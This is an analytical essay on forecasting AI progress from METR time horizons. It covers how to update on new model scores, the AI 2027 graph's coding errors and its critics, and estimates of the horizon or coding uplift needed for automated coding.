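A conditional path therefore has to be compared with other paths, not with the forecaster's median, which is a date and doesn't specify a score. If her median is 2036, she already thought it likely that new models would fall below the 2030 path, so a score below it doesn't by itself show that 2036 is too early. A reason to move the median later would have to come from comparing how probable the score was on paths that arrive around 2036 with how probable it was on paths that arrive later.

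The forecaster can make the opposite mistake of thinking that missing the 2030 path changes nothing because it was never her median. She gave early dates some probability, and the miss lowers it, so her distribution should move a little later even if the median barely changes.

### A curve that was always going to look right

Besides making a miss look more important than it is, a curve can do the same for a hit, particularly if its author tuned it to pass through the most recent scores.

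Suppose two people fit curves to the same data. One assumes accelerating growth and puts the milestone in 2029, while the other assumes steady growth and puts it in 2035. For the next model, the accelerating curve predicts 126 minutes and the steady curve predicts 120. The model scores exactly 126. Assuming an error of half a doubling, this result favours 2029 over 2035 by only 1.01 to 1. Ten independent results like this would raise the ratio to only 1.1 to 1. If the steady curve had predicted 63 minutes, the same single score would have favoured 2029 by 7.4 to 1.

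*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that, in psychology, showing that a theory fits the data leaves out three things readers need to know: how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely other outcomes were. The accelerating curve fails on the third point because the next score was always likely to be near 120 minutes. A much lower score would have been strong evidence against both curves but would have done little to show which was better.

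Their critics replied with examples of theories, including Kepler's, that had first won support by fitting data well. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that Kepler's case showed good practice, because his theory clearly ruled out some possible observations and the data might plausibly have contradicted it. A curve of AI progress can pass the same test if its author names a score that the curve rules out but a serious rival allows.

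### Choosing the curve afterwards

When a forecaster has published several curves, people can pick the one that suits them once they know the score. Suppose there are five curves, whose predictions for the next model are spaced one standard error apart, and the middle one is true. Whatever the model scores, a critic can cite a curve that it missed by at least two standard errors, and there is a 99% chance that a supporter can cite one within half a standard error of the score.

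A similar problem arises when a theory is too vague to pick out one curve in advance. Suppose someone says that progress is accelerating but not by how much, so the theory allows curves that predict any horizon from 60 to 240 minutes. A rival predicts 120 minutes, and each curve again has an error of half a doubling. The model scores 200 minutes. The first person now draws an accelerating curve through 200 and claims that the result favors their theory by 3 to 1. But before the release, the theory's probability was spread over the whole range. If it was spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the result favors the theory by only 1.3 to 1. A score of 120 would have favored the rival by 1.7 to 1, even though someone could have drawn an accelerating curve through that point too.

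People also choose which releases to discuss. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the public checks forecasts only after extreme events, a worse forecaster can look better. In its simulation, each outcome has a predictable part and a larger random part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts that value, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. In the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

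The perfect forecaster loses there because very high outcomes are mostly luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part is only 0.67 on average, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33, while the extremist forecast is too high by 1.17. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts by outcome makes even well-calibrated ones look too moderate, which tempts forecasters to exaggerate. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), some recent comparisons of AI weather models still score only the forecasts for days when an extreme event occurred, so false alarms don't lower a model's score.

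If people look back at AI forecasts only after a spectacular release, whoever always predicts spectacular releases will seem to have the best judgement, and if they look back only after a disappointing one, whoever is always sceptical will. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what was predicted rather than by what happened. For AI, that means collecting every prediction that the next leading model would at least double the record, and counting how many came true.

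Another remedy is to score the whole forecast, so that nobody has to choose a curve. The logarithmic score, which Lerch and colleagues discuss, is −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the actual result y. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. In the three-curve example, the forecaster with 10% on the fast curve gave the result of 100 minutes 1.9 times as much density as the forecaster with 60% on it. So the result that seemed to refute the fast curve is only modest evidence about which forecaster is better.

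### Bands of simulated paths

A forecaster with a formal model can draw a band of simulated paths as well as a line. The band shows how large a miss must be to count as unusual, which a single line does not. If a new release has a horizon of 100 minutes when the line is at 200, that result might be routine for one forecaster and nearly impossible for another.

A forecast's paths usually show true capability, but a published score also contains measurement error, so scores can fall outside the forecast's band more often than its stated coverage implies. Suppose the paths at a given date have a standard deviation of half a doubling, and measurement adds an independent error of the same size. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, 36% of scores will then fall outside its 80% band, instead of 20%.

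Bands can also hide the shape of the paths they summarize. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. All of their simulated epidemics peak at more than 4,000 cases, but on different days. The epidemiologists take percentiles separately for each day, when most of the epidemics are not at their peak, so the percentiles are too low and the islanders prepare for only 2,000 to 3,000 cases. The same happened with real forecasts for Denmark, where 67% of the peaks in one set of 500 simulations were above the 75th percentile for the day on which they occurred.

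Time horizons have no peak of this kind, but they might jump. Suppose that on every simulated path the best horizon stays at one hour until a breakthrough raises it to eight, and that the breakthrough is equally likely in each month of the year. For most of the year, the 80% band runs from one hour to eight. No path ever has a three-hour horizon, even though that value looks typical because it is inside the band. Every path jumps from the bottom of the band to the top. If the real horizon does the same after nine months, people may wrongly think that the forecast was first too fast and then too slow.

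Juul and colleagues suggest ranking whole curves instead of ranking each day's values separately. They repeatedly draw a random group of curves, find the area the group spans, and give a point to every curve that stays inside it throughout. They then plot the area covered by the highest-scoring half of the curves. They also suggest counting the simulations in which a particular event happens, which is probably more useful for judging a new model.

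Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 simulated paths, of which 200 reach the milestone by 2030. After a release, she counts the paths on which the best horizon at the release date is close to the measured one, and finds 60 among the 200 early paths and 480 among the other 800. A horizon close to the measured one was therefore half as probable on the early paths (30% against 60%), and the chance of the milestone by 2030 falls from 20% to 60/540, or 11%. She can calculate this without deciding which paths are central or fringe, but she has to trust that her model's early paths include the realistic ways of reaching the milestone early.

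### The case for a single line

A single line is still easier to check than a band. If it gives a horizon of four hours for December, anyone can compare that with the horizon of the best model that month. A band from ten minutes to a month rules out very little, so it is hard to prove wrong. A forecaster who draws a line also has to commit to an order of events. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his group wrote its scenario because it saw no good ones that tried to work through the future from start to finish. The group's reply to titotal adds that several concrete scenarios would be better than one.

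The drawback of publishing a single curve is that readers take it for the whole forecast. If the forecaster in the three-curve example had published only her fast curve, a reader could have thought she gave the milestone an 80% chance by 2030, nearly four times her real figure. When the next model reached half the predicted horizon, that reader would have had no other curve to compare it with and might reasonably have decided that the whole forecast had failed. She could have prevented most of this with a caption stating that she gave the curve a 10% chance and listing what her other two curves predicted for the next model.

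Forecasters can also publish the forecasting model itself. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, using weights that each author chose, and readers can explore the model on a website. Readers learn much more about the uncertainty this way than from one fixed line. But supporters and critics can also choose from an almost unlimited number of curves once a score is out, so the forecaster needs to save a dated copy of the settings before each release.

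## What did the AI 2027 graph show, and how were new models read against it?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which a leading AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. When it came out in April 2025, the authors used a graph in a note beside the text to help explain why they thought that date was plausible. The graph showed METR's 80% time horizons, with a dot for each past model and a dotted curve extending into the future. On the logarithmic vertical axis, the curve bent upward and reached four hours at the end of 2025. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. People soon began adding new models to the graph to see whether the story was coming true.

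### A curve with a fixed destination

The AI 2027 group set the story's timeline before drawing the graph. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, but the group kept the original dates because moving the story's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. METR published its time horizons only when the scenario was nearly finished. The group then drew a curve that would reach the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at about the time one appears in the story. They took that horizon to be close to Lifland's median estimate of ten years.

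The forecasting model used 10% instead of 15%, and Lifland and Jurkovic each put the probability of superexponential growth below 50%. Lifland has since said that he already thought superexponential growth was probably right, but gave it no more weight than exponential growth because he knew of little data supporting it and many people disagreed.

The group says it used 15% as a crude substitute for AI speeding up AI research, which the model assumes but the graph left out. The higher percentage makes the arrival date much earlier. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, reaching ten years takes 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and 28 months if each is 15% shorter. But the change makes almost no difference in the first year. By the end of December 2025, the 10% rule gives 65 minutes and the 15% rule gives 69. Both are far below the four hours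 on the published curve, and the group found the main reason for the gap only that autumn.

### o3 lands on the curve

OpenAI released o3 two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* that the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models matched the group's faster predicted curve rather than METR's seven-month doubling trend. His caption identified the curved green line as *AI 2027*'s prediction and the straight black line as METR's trend. Kokotajlo also shared the graph and thought the new data looked consistent with the superexponential prediction, but he warned that it was much too early to call.

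The evidence was even weaker than that warning suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If both lines start there, then by o3's release seven weeks later the line that doubles every seven months reaches 17.7 minutes, and the forecasting model's superexponential formula reaches 19.3. METR measured 20 minutes for o3. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, that result is only 1.06 times as likely under the formula as under the seven-month line.

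o3 looked more decisive on the graph because the straight line represented METR's long-run trend, and recent models were already above it. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post from a few days earlier, quoted METR's remark that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend by an amount that was hard to distinguish from noise. Earlier models had therefore already shown most of o3's distance from the line, and anyone who had taken them into account learned very little from the new dot.

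Kokotajlo did not change his forecast. When a reader asked whether the new results would make him move his dates earlier, he said he would wait until summer, because if the trend was really accelerating, it would be clear by then.

### What titotal found

titotal's June 2025 critique of the forecasting model also covered the graph, which titotal considered false because readers would assume that it came from the model. titotal, a computational physicist, had searched the code without finding any trace of the curve, and Lifland confirmed that no version of the model had produced it. He had meant it to give a rough sense of the model, without much precision.

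The graph also wrongly put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors told titotal that those two models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal replied that it was odd to reject GPT-3's two-second horizon and keep GPT-3.5's eight-second one, especially since the missing dots made the curve look worse. A later version of the graph restored the dots, but it showed 50% horizons, which the forecast had never projected, and the authors adjusted the curve to go with the new dots. A curve that changes when its authors add old models is a poor test of the forecast it is supposed to represent, even though fitting a curve to data is normal.

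titotal noticed, too, that the curve didn't follow its own caption. On the original graph, the horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds, then only about a year to reach 30 seconds. That is a reduction of roughly a third, not 15%.

In response to the critique, Lifland plotted the published curve against simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Those runs were already faster than his median, which was August 2027 in one version of his model and December 2028 in the other. The curve lay at the edge of these runs, so it was unusually fast in 2025 even compared with runs chosen for reaching that milestone early. titotal concluded that new models landing on the curve were no evidence for the forecast.

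### The authors' account

Lifland said in a comment that the curve was a simplified version of the model. He had wanted it to show roughly what happens in the story, not the group's median forecast. Nobody had compared it with the model's runs before publication. He had planned to replace it with a typical run but ran out of time before the deadline. He accepted that he should have given this higher priority or labelled the graph more clearly.

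Another reader asked why the group hadn't picked a simulated run that matched the story. Kokotajlo answered that this would have been annoying and taken longer, and that the 15% curve seemed good enough when the error bars were so large. The reader worried that the mathematics made the story more credible without having influenced it much. Someone else argued that forecasters who choose both the curve and its settings by intuition might as well draw the line by hand.

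One commenter defended the calculations as a check that the story didn't contradict known trends, and thought nobody should treat them as the source of its dates. This fits the history, since the authors had chosen 2027 before they saw METR's data. But very different curves can pass such a check, as titotal's six showed, so the graph could show that the story was compatible with the past but not that its forecast was more likely than the others.

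Lifland also argued that the mistake had worked against the group. On a correct graph, o3 would have been slightly above the predicted trend instead of right on it, which he considered a very slight reason to expect AI sooner than in *AI 2027*. He was right about the direction. When both start from the model's publication on 1 April, the formula gives about 16 minutes for o3's release date, and o3 scored 20, but the gap is only 0.3 doublings, well within the error of a single measurement. The group later added that the result was mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doubling time was shrinking.

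### Running the model backwards

A more serious complaint was that the model itself fitted past data badly. titotal ran it backwards from 2025 and compared the results with METR's measurements. The exponential version did not match them very well, and the superexponential version did not match the older AI models at all.

Much of the problem came from how the model handled AI's effect on research speed. It assumed that AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland's median estimate for the speedup from a superhuman coder was 8.5 times. The code moved between these values in equal proportional steps, so the factor halfway was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Extended backward, the same rule gives a factor of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools made researchers much slower than they would have been without AI. Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding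 assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%.

The group replied that this was a bug. Lifland had intended to apply the rule only to the part of the factor above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway value is then 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Running the model backwards brings the factor closer to 1 but never below it. With this correction, the superexponential version fitted the past much better. The exponential version did better from 2024 onward but worse on the three oldest points.

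The authors admit that the good fit was partly luck. They had not run the model backwards before publishing it, and would have found the bug if they had. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with other corrections, many prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The corrected model fits the past better, and it lowers the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

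Lifland is not sure how much a good fit to past data should count. On AXRP he said that he had set the strength of the acceleration mainly by estimating how much harder one jump in task length is than another, without knowing what curve his estimates would produce. He expects horizons to grow superexponentially eventually, whatever they have done so far, so tuning the curve to past data felt a bit like cheating. He still gave the data some weight, because fitting the past counts in a curve's favor.

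### GPT-5 against four hours

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, the summer Kokotajlo had been waiting for. Its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A LessWrong reader compared this with the four hours shown on the AI 2027 graph and saw it as strong evidence against the forecast.

GPT-5's score was from August, but the graph's four-hour figure was for the end of December. The reader compared them anyway, arguing that GPT-5 would probably be the biggest release of the year and that it was hard to see how a model with eight times its horizon could appear by December. That argument was a prediction about the next five months, and GPT-5's score alone could not confirm it.

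If the curve started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in late February, it had to double four times to reach four hours by the end of the year. At a steady pace, it would have reached 65 minutes by 7 August, when GPT-5 was released. The curve bends upward, so its true August value was lower. Even 65 minutes is at the edge of METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon (8 to 65 minutes), while the December value of four hours is far outside it. GPT-5 was at most 1.4 doublings below the curve's August value, compared with 3.3 doublings below its December value.

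Lifland apologised for the simplified curve and said it was reasonable to judge the group by it. He defended the model itself using simulated runs in which growth is superexponential and a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. He thought this defence held for the central path among runs where the coder arrives in March 2027, with or without the correction for research speed, though the corrected version did slightly worse. He expected the version of the model he had updated in May to do slightly worse still.

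The formula supports Lifland. It gives 29 minutes for 7 August if it starts on 1 April, when the group published the forecasting model, and 35 minutes if it starts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release date. GPT-5's 25 minutes was at most half a doubling below either figure. But Lifland had chosen runs that reach the milestone in March 2027, so GPT-5's compatibility with them showed only that the early date was still possible. The reader had good evidence that the published curve was too fast, but Lifland could reasonably say that this revealed little about the forecasting model.

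The choice of starting date also affects how fast progress seems to have been. In its longer reply to titotal, the group used 26 minutes for GPT-5. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, in line with METR's long-run trend, and about every four months since the forecasting model's publication, in line with the faster recent trend. However, the group got the second figure by counting 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The gap is actually 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The earlier start is also fairer, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score should be dated to February.

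### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, between the lines

In November the AI researcher Samuel Albanie offered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes as a data point for "that ai 2027 graph". Kokotajlo agreed that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and said his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

The blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* placed the model between the two plotted lines, closer to the straight one. It later described the model as substantially above the trend line but well below the double-exponential curve. A reader could conclude that progress was ahead of schedule by treating the straight line as the forecast, or behind schedule by treating the curve as the forecast.

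The height of a single dot is also a poor measure of the current growth rate. From GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three and a half months later, the horizon grew by 0.24 doublings, a rate of one doubling every 14 months. That was slower than the straight line's slope, but the new dot was still above the line because earlier models had already pulled ahead of it. This single step is too small and too noisy to show a slowdown.

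### Why the curve was so high

That autumn, well after titotal's critique, the group found another mistake, this time in the code that drew the curve. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, but the code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm.

The code was supposed to make each doubling of the horizon take 15% less time than the one before. Instead, it applied the 15% reduction each time the total number of doublings since some starting point doubled. Going from four doublings to eight therefore took about 15% less time than going from two to four. Four doublings had to fit into about 85% of the time that two had taken, so each took, on average, less than half as long as before.

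The function behind the published graph was

y = e^(0.395 × t^1.15)

where y is the height of the curve on the logarithmic axis and t is time. (The exponent of 1.15 was a second, smaller mistake.) On such an axis, exponential growth in the horizon would make y rise in a straight line. Here y itself grows faster than exponentially. A reader had asked soon after publication why the authors had fitted a double exponential, which was a fairly accurate description. titotal had also measured a symptom of the bug when the second doubling on the graph took a third less time than the first. The published curve wasn't even the same kind of curve as the forecasting formula. It climbs extremely fast but, unlike the formula, has a finite value on every date.

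The group then plotted the original curve, a corrected 15% curve and a central run from the model together. The corrected curve was still somewhat faster than the central run in the near term, but it lay fairly comfortably among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The original was well above both in 2025 but reached a similar level by the start of 2027, so its error was largest while people were using it to judge new models.

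The authors apologised, but thought titotal had exaggerated the importance of the graph. They said the caption had never claimed that the curve came from the forecasting model, and that most people who saw it on Twitter didn't know there was a model and would have taken the curve to show AI progress in the story, as intended. This is a fair defence of the graph as an illustration, but it is less convincing for the later posts, where Alexander presented the curve as a prediction that new data supported. The group has since published a revised graph that shows the model's runs beside the original curve, and added a note that 2027 was the group's most likely year and that its medians were later.

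### The models of 2026

After the end of 2025, the curve only rises, so any later model with an 80% horizon below four hours is below it. *Reevaluating AI 2027* lists METR's revised 80% horizons for the leading models since o3, and none reaches four hours. The table compares these horizons with the 10% formula, starting from 15 minutes on either 1 April or 24 February 2025, and with a seven-month doubling time starting in February.

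| Model | Date | METR's 80% horizon | 10% formula | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 38 min | 29–35 min | 26 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 54 min | 51–62 min | 36 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 66 min | 58–72 min | 39 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 min | 81–102 min | 46 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 90 min | 89–112 min | 48 min |
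| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 186 min | 120–153 min | 56 min |

The reader's August prediction was right. At the end of 2025, the best model was at 66 minutes, 1.9 doublings below the published curve. Three months later, Mythos Preview was still below the curve's value for the end of December. Yet GPT-5.2 was almost exactly where the forecasting model's formula would have put it.

That match is weaker than it looks, because the formula starts from a score on METR's old tasks and the newer models were scored on its new ones. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 38. If the other scores rose by the same factor, GPT-5.2 would have had about 43 minutes on the old tasks and Opus 4.6 about 46, much closer to the seven-month line than to the formula. Mythos Preview would have had about 122 minutes, which still fits the formula. The published curve is too high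 on either set of tasks.

*Reevaluating AI 2027* argues that the scenario's main error was to expect superexponential progress without new architectures, and that the horizon has instead grown exponentially since o3. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the last model included. From o3's revised 30 minutes to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90 minutes, the horizon doubled every 195 days. Adding Mythos Preview shortens that to 135 days. Neither rate is fast enough to return to the published curve. To get from Mythos Preview's 186 minutes to ten years by March 2027, the horizon would have to double almost 13 times in eleven months, or about once every 27 days.

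## What does a longer time horizon say about the date of full coding automation?

Nobody has observed the time horizon at which AI could automate all coding, and forecasters' guesses vary widely. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years.

The table below gives the wait for several thresholds. It starts from the 3.1-hour 80% horizon that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and counts from the model's launch in April. A working year is 2,000 hours, so a working month is 167.

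months = doubling time × log₂(threshold / 3.1 hours)

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.7 | 23 months (March 2028) | 32 months (December 2028) |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, 2025) | 6.3 | 25 months (May 2028) | 35 months (March 2029) |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 9.3 | 37 months (May 2029) | 51 months (July 2030) |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, until April 2026) | 10.9 | 44 months (December 2029) | 60 months (April 2031) |
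| 10 years (Lifland, 2025) | 12.7 | 51 months (July 2030) | 70 months (February 2032) |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds are for the superhuman coder, before they add time for its speed and cost. Kokotajlo's thresholds are for the automated coder.

These dates come from a plain exponential and are not a forecast. They leave out AI speeding up AI research, a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power, and superexponential growth, which would bring the dates for different thresholds closer together. *The Customer Is the Builder* predicts an 80% horizon of one month between September 2028 and August 2030, later than the table's March 2028, largely because it extends lines fitted to many models instead of starting from the newest one.

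If Mythos Preview's time horizon had been twice as long, every date in the four-month column would be four months earlier. Raising the threshold from one month to ten years makes the date 28 months later, a shift as large as seven such doublings would cause. The threshold also affects how far evidence about the rate of progress should move a forecast. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 adds 9 months to a forecast with a one-month threshold and 19 months to one with a ten-year threshold, so the same run of disappointing scores should move the second forecast about twice as far.

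A new model can also lead forecasters to change the threshold itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the AI Futures Project's April update. The model's 80% horizon was 70 minutes, against 66 for GPT-5.2, which is about ten days of progress at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's lower threshold moved his forecast more than six months earlier. Lowering the threshold can be reasonable, since the horizon is only a proxy and a model may be more useful than its score suggests. But outsiders can't check how far an impression should move a threshold, as they can with a score.

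### Where the thresholds come from

Lifland and Jurkovic explain how they chose such different numbers. Lifland first guessed that AI would need a horizon of six months on real coding work, measured by how long the best engineers would take with strong incentives. He then raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work and its human testers are slower than the best engineers. His main worry was that real projects often give poor feedback. He also saw a reason to lower the number, since METR's automatic scoring is sometimes stricter than a real employer would be.

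Lifland thinks that a time horizon measured on a benchmark overstates the real one by a factor of 20. That adjustment accounts for 4.3 of the 6.3 doublings between his threshold and Jurkovic's. Their different views of real work account for at most the other two.

Jurkovic noted that the human testers would have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR scored them like an AI, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached a month. He took a horizon of ten years as a sensible upper bound, and thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

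Neither Jurkovic nor Lifland was confident about the required horizon. If time horizons double every four months, models would reach it between early 2027 and September 2029 under Jurkovic's 80% range (16 to 4,000 hours), and between March 2028 and October 2032 under Lifland's range (one month to 1,200 years).

They also had to choose a success rate. If an AI's skills were as balanced as a person's, they thought a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough, partly because METR bases a task's length only on the people who finished it. Today's models have much more uneven skills, which suggested a rate of 90% or more. They settled on 80% because they expected later models to be more balanced and because METR already publishes time horizons at that rate.

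### From benchmark tasks to real engineering

The same AI can have very different horizons on different kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite when a software task is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. For Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, that would mean about six weeks of work on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second. At four months per doubling, going from the shorter horizon to the longer one would take almost two years.

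When a task is easy to check, the AI can write its own tests and keep improving its solution until they pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and judged that the AI had done 3 to 12 months' worth, with low code quality. On a hard AI research problem that was also easy to check, but where others had already found most of the improvements, the AI made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which ones to pursue.

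Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which experiments to run, so Greenblatt expects even very strong performance on easily checked tasks to speed up research only moderately before something else becomes the bottleneck. Reliability matters too. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that take people years or decades, but would reach a 90% success rate only on those that take hours or days.

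His factor of two or three for company work is much smaller than Lifland's 20 or the 33 from Naam's comparison with OpenAI's own research tasks. If real work requires a six-month horizon, a factor of 2.5 means a benchmark horizon of 15 months, and a factor of 33 means more than 16 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, models would reach the second threshold about 15 months after the first.

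Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for the gap in another way. They imagined an AI that could reliably do month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and ready-made tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code. They estimated how long each remaining obstacle would take to overcome at the 2024 rate of AI progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Remaining obstacle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
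|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 months | 3 months | 18.3 months |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 2 months |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 months | 0.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Thirtyfold speed and numbers, at low cost | 6.9 months | 6 months | 13.5 months |
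| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 months | 3 months | 14.7 months |

The medians add up to about 25, 17 and 62 months. An automated coder doesn't need the thirtyfold speed, and without that row the totals are 18, 11 and 48 months. Adding medians underestimates the total, because any of these obstacles might take far longer than its median. Lifland's 80% range for working without ready-made feedback, for example, ran from less than a month to almost four years.

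A little data supported the estimates for feedback. Jurkovic compared METR's cleaner tasks with its messier ones, which are more like real work. On messier tasks of under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best success rate, about 60%, in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. For tasks longer than an hour, the lag was seven months. If the lag stays constant, dates taken from the benchmark trend will be too early by that amount.

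After GPT-5, Redwood Research estimated a median gap of about two years between 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks and full automation of research engineering, even with AI speeding up the research. Greenblatt doubted that horizons beyond a month would mean much, so he preferred to estimate the remaining gap in calendar time. Two years is 4.3 doublings at his 170-day doubling time, so his estimate is roughly equivalent to a threshold of 20 months of work. If AI research speeds up, the same two years could correspond to a much longer horizon.

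*The Customer Is the Builder* argues that an AI may complete a month-long task and still leave software that nobody can safely deploy or maintain. A company that wants to replace its engineers needs deployment and maintenance to work as well.

### Good benchmark forecasts, different timelines

Epoch AI examined 421 people's predictions of AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

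| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

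The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting revenue figure, but Epoch calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure (about $6.4 billion) would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small advantage of those with later dates could easily have been chance, so the year's results were only weak evidence about which group had the better timelines.

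Epoch argues that a person can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting low benchmark scores. Its example is the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. If both expect the same score, that score can't favour either view. Epoch also thinks that overestimating the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their minds.

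This defence is sound unless the forecaster got their date by extrapolating the benchmark. A forecaster who dismisses every benchmark also needs to say what evidence would change their mind. Epoch's doubt about RE-Bench is specific enough to test. The benchmark's tasks give quick feedback and rarely involve several jobs at once, so an AI could do very well on them and still be unable to automate research in a codebase of millions of lines.

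### Extrapolating coding uplift

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to how heavily the AI Futures Project's model relies on time horizons. One of that model's 33 inputs sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is a more direct measure of automation than time horizon.

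Kokotajlo also preferred uplift. In December 2025 he called it a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data", meaning a good study every six months. No such series of studies existed by August 2026, but the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue to its model as alternatives to the time horizon.

The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so subtracting 1 leaves AI's contribution.

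months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The forecast depends less on the required uplift than it did on the required time horizon. Across the whole range of uplift thresholds, from 10 to 32, it moves only from 16 months to 25. But nobody has observed this threshold either. The full model's median was 32, and Kokotajlo lowered it because AI could do some coding tasks even if it did them less efficiently than people.

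The present uplift is harder to estimate. In February, METR (2026) estimated from an experiment with open-source developers that AI tools cut task time by 18% for those who had been in its earlier study and by 4% for newcomers. These are uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

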